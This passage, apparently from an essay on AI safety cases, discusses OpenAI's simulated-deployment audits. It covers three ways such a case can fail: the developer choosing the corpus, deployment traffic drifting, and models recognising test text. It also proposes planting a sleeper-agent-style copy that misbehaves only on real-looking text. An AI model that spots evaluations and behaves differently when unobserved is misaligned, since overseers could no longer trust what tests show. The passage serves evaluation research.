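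OpenAI published a claim of this kind in its work on simulated deployments. Before examining the production data for GPT-5.4, the researchers committed to the hypothesis that no new kind of misaligned behaviour occurred in ChatGPT traffic at or above about 0.003%. This rate, 3 in 100,000, is the bound that the $3/n$ rule gives for 100,000 conversations. Their audit of the real traffic found no new kind, which is consistent with the hypothesis. The claim specifies a population and a rate, and other evidence could have refuted it. However, it depends on the audit, whose sensitivity the researchers tested on only one natural behaviour. The audit would miss any kind of failure it cannot recognise, both before and after release.

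A good safety case also lists the ways in which its evidence could be sound and its conclusion still wrong. Three matter most here.

**The developer chose the corpus.** A company under pressure to release a model may, without meaning to mislead anyone, settle on text that makes the model look good. Committing to a sampling rule in advance helps, but it is hard to do cleanly. The GPT-5.4 predictions, for example, included a pipeline improvement that the researchers made after the model's release. An outside group could choose the planted triggers and keep them secret until the reviewers have reported. Outsiders can also repeat part of the work on public text. When OpenAI's researchers replaced recent production data with WildChat, whose conversations date from 2023 and 2024, the typical error in their predicted rates rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. At least for chat, that loss of accuracy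 is acceptable in exchange for an independent check.

None of this helps with text the developer could not or did not include. The OpenAI study left out enterprise accounts, the API, the Codex coding agent, employee traffic and every conversation with an attached file. The claim therefore has to list the exclusions, and another part of the safety case has to address them.

**Deployment traffic drifts away from the corpus.** Suppose the library appears in 1 context in 100,000 when the developer collects the text. A new customer then brings in 5% of all traffic and names the library in half of its sessions. The library now appears in 1 context in 40, a rate 2,500 times higher, even though the model's weights are the same.

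For ordinary chat, the OpenAI results on drift are fairly encouraging. The researchers estimate that the change in users' conversations between two GPT-5 releases would by itself have caused errors of at most about a factor of 2.5. They warn against assuming the same when a model gains new abilities, as OpenAI's long-running model did. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited use by OpenAI's own staff produced failures that the pre-release evaluations had not captured, and that the company paused access while it built new ones.

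So the claim should carry a date and list the events that would invalidate it, such as a new tool, a longer maximum session or a large new group of users. The developer also has to check again after release. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) argues that measures such as clicks, retention and task completion do not validate claims about alignment, so usage statistics alone are not enough. The developer could check the claim by repeating the comparison on fresh conversations, and would not need to repeat the planted tests as long as the procedure stayed the same.

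**The model recognises test text.** Staged scenarios may show only how the new checkpoint behaves when tested. OpenAI's researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts as tests or real use. It labelled 98.9 to 100% of transcripts in each group of traditional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. Many of the mislabelled real conversations came from people trying out the model or asking for help with school work.

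Drawing the text from real use mostly removes this objection, since the rate for simulated deployments was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real traffic. A developer can run the same classifier on its own comparison corpus and report the result next to the claim. A low rate does not prove that the checkpoint internally represents the text as real, because the classifier runs separately and reads only the transcript.

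The developer can test this more directly by planting a change. It could train a copy whose bad behaviour appears only when the text looks like real use, much as the original sleeper agents responded to signs of deployment, and then run the comparison once on staged scenarios and once on logs. If the reviewers find the change in the logs but miss it in the scenarios, the developer should not treat finding nothing on staged text as evidence about real use.
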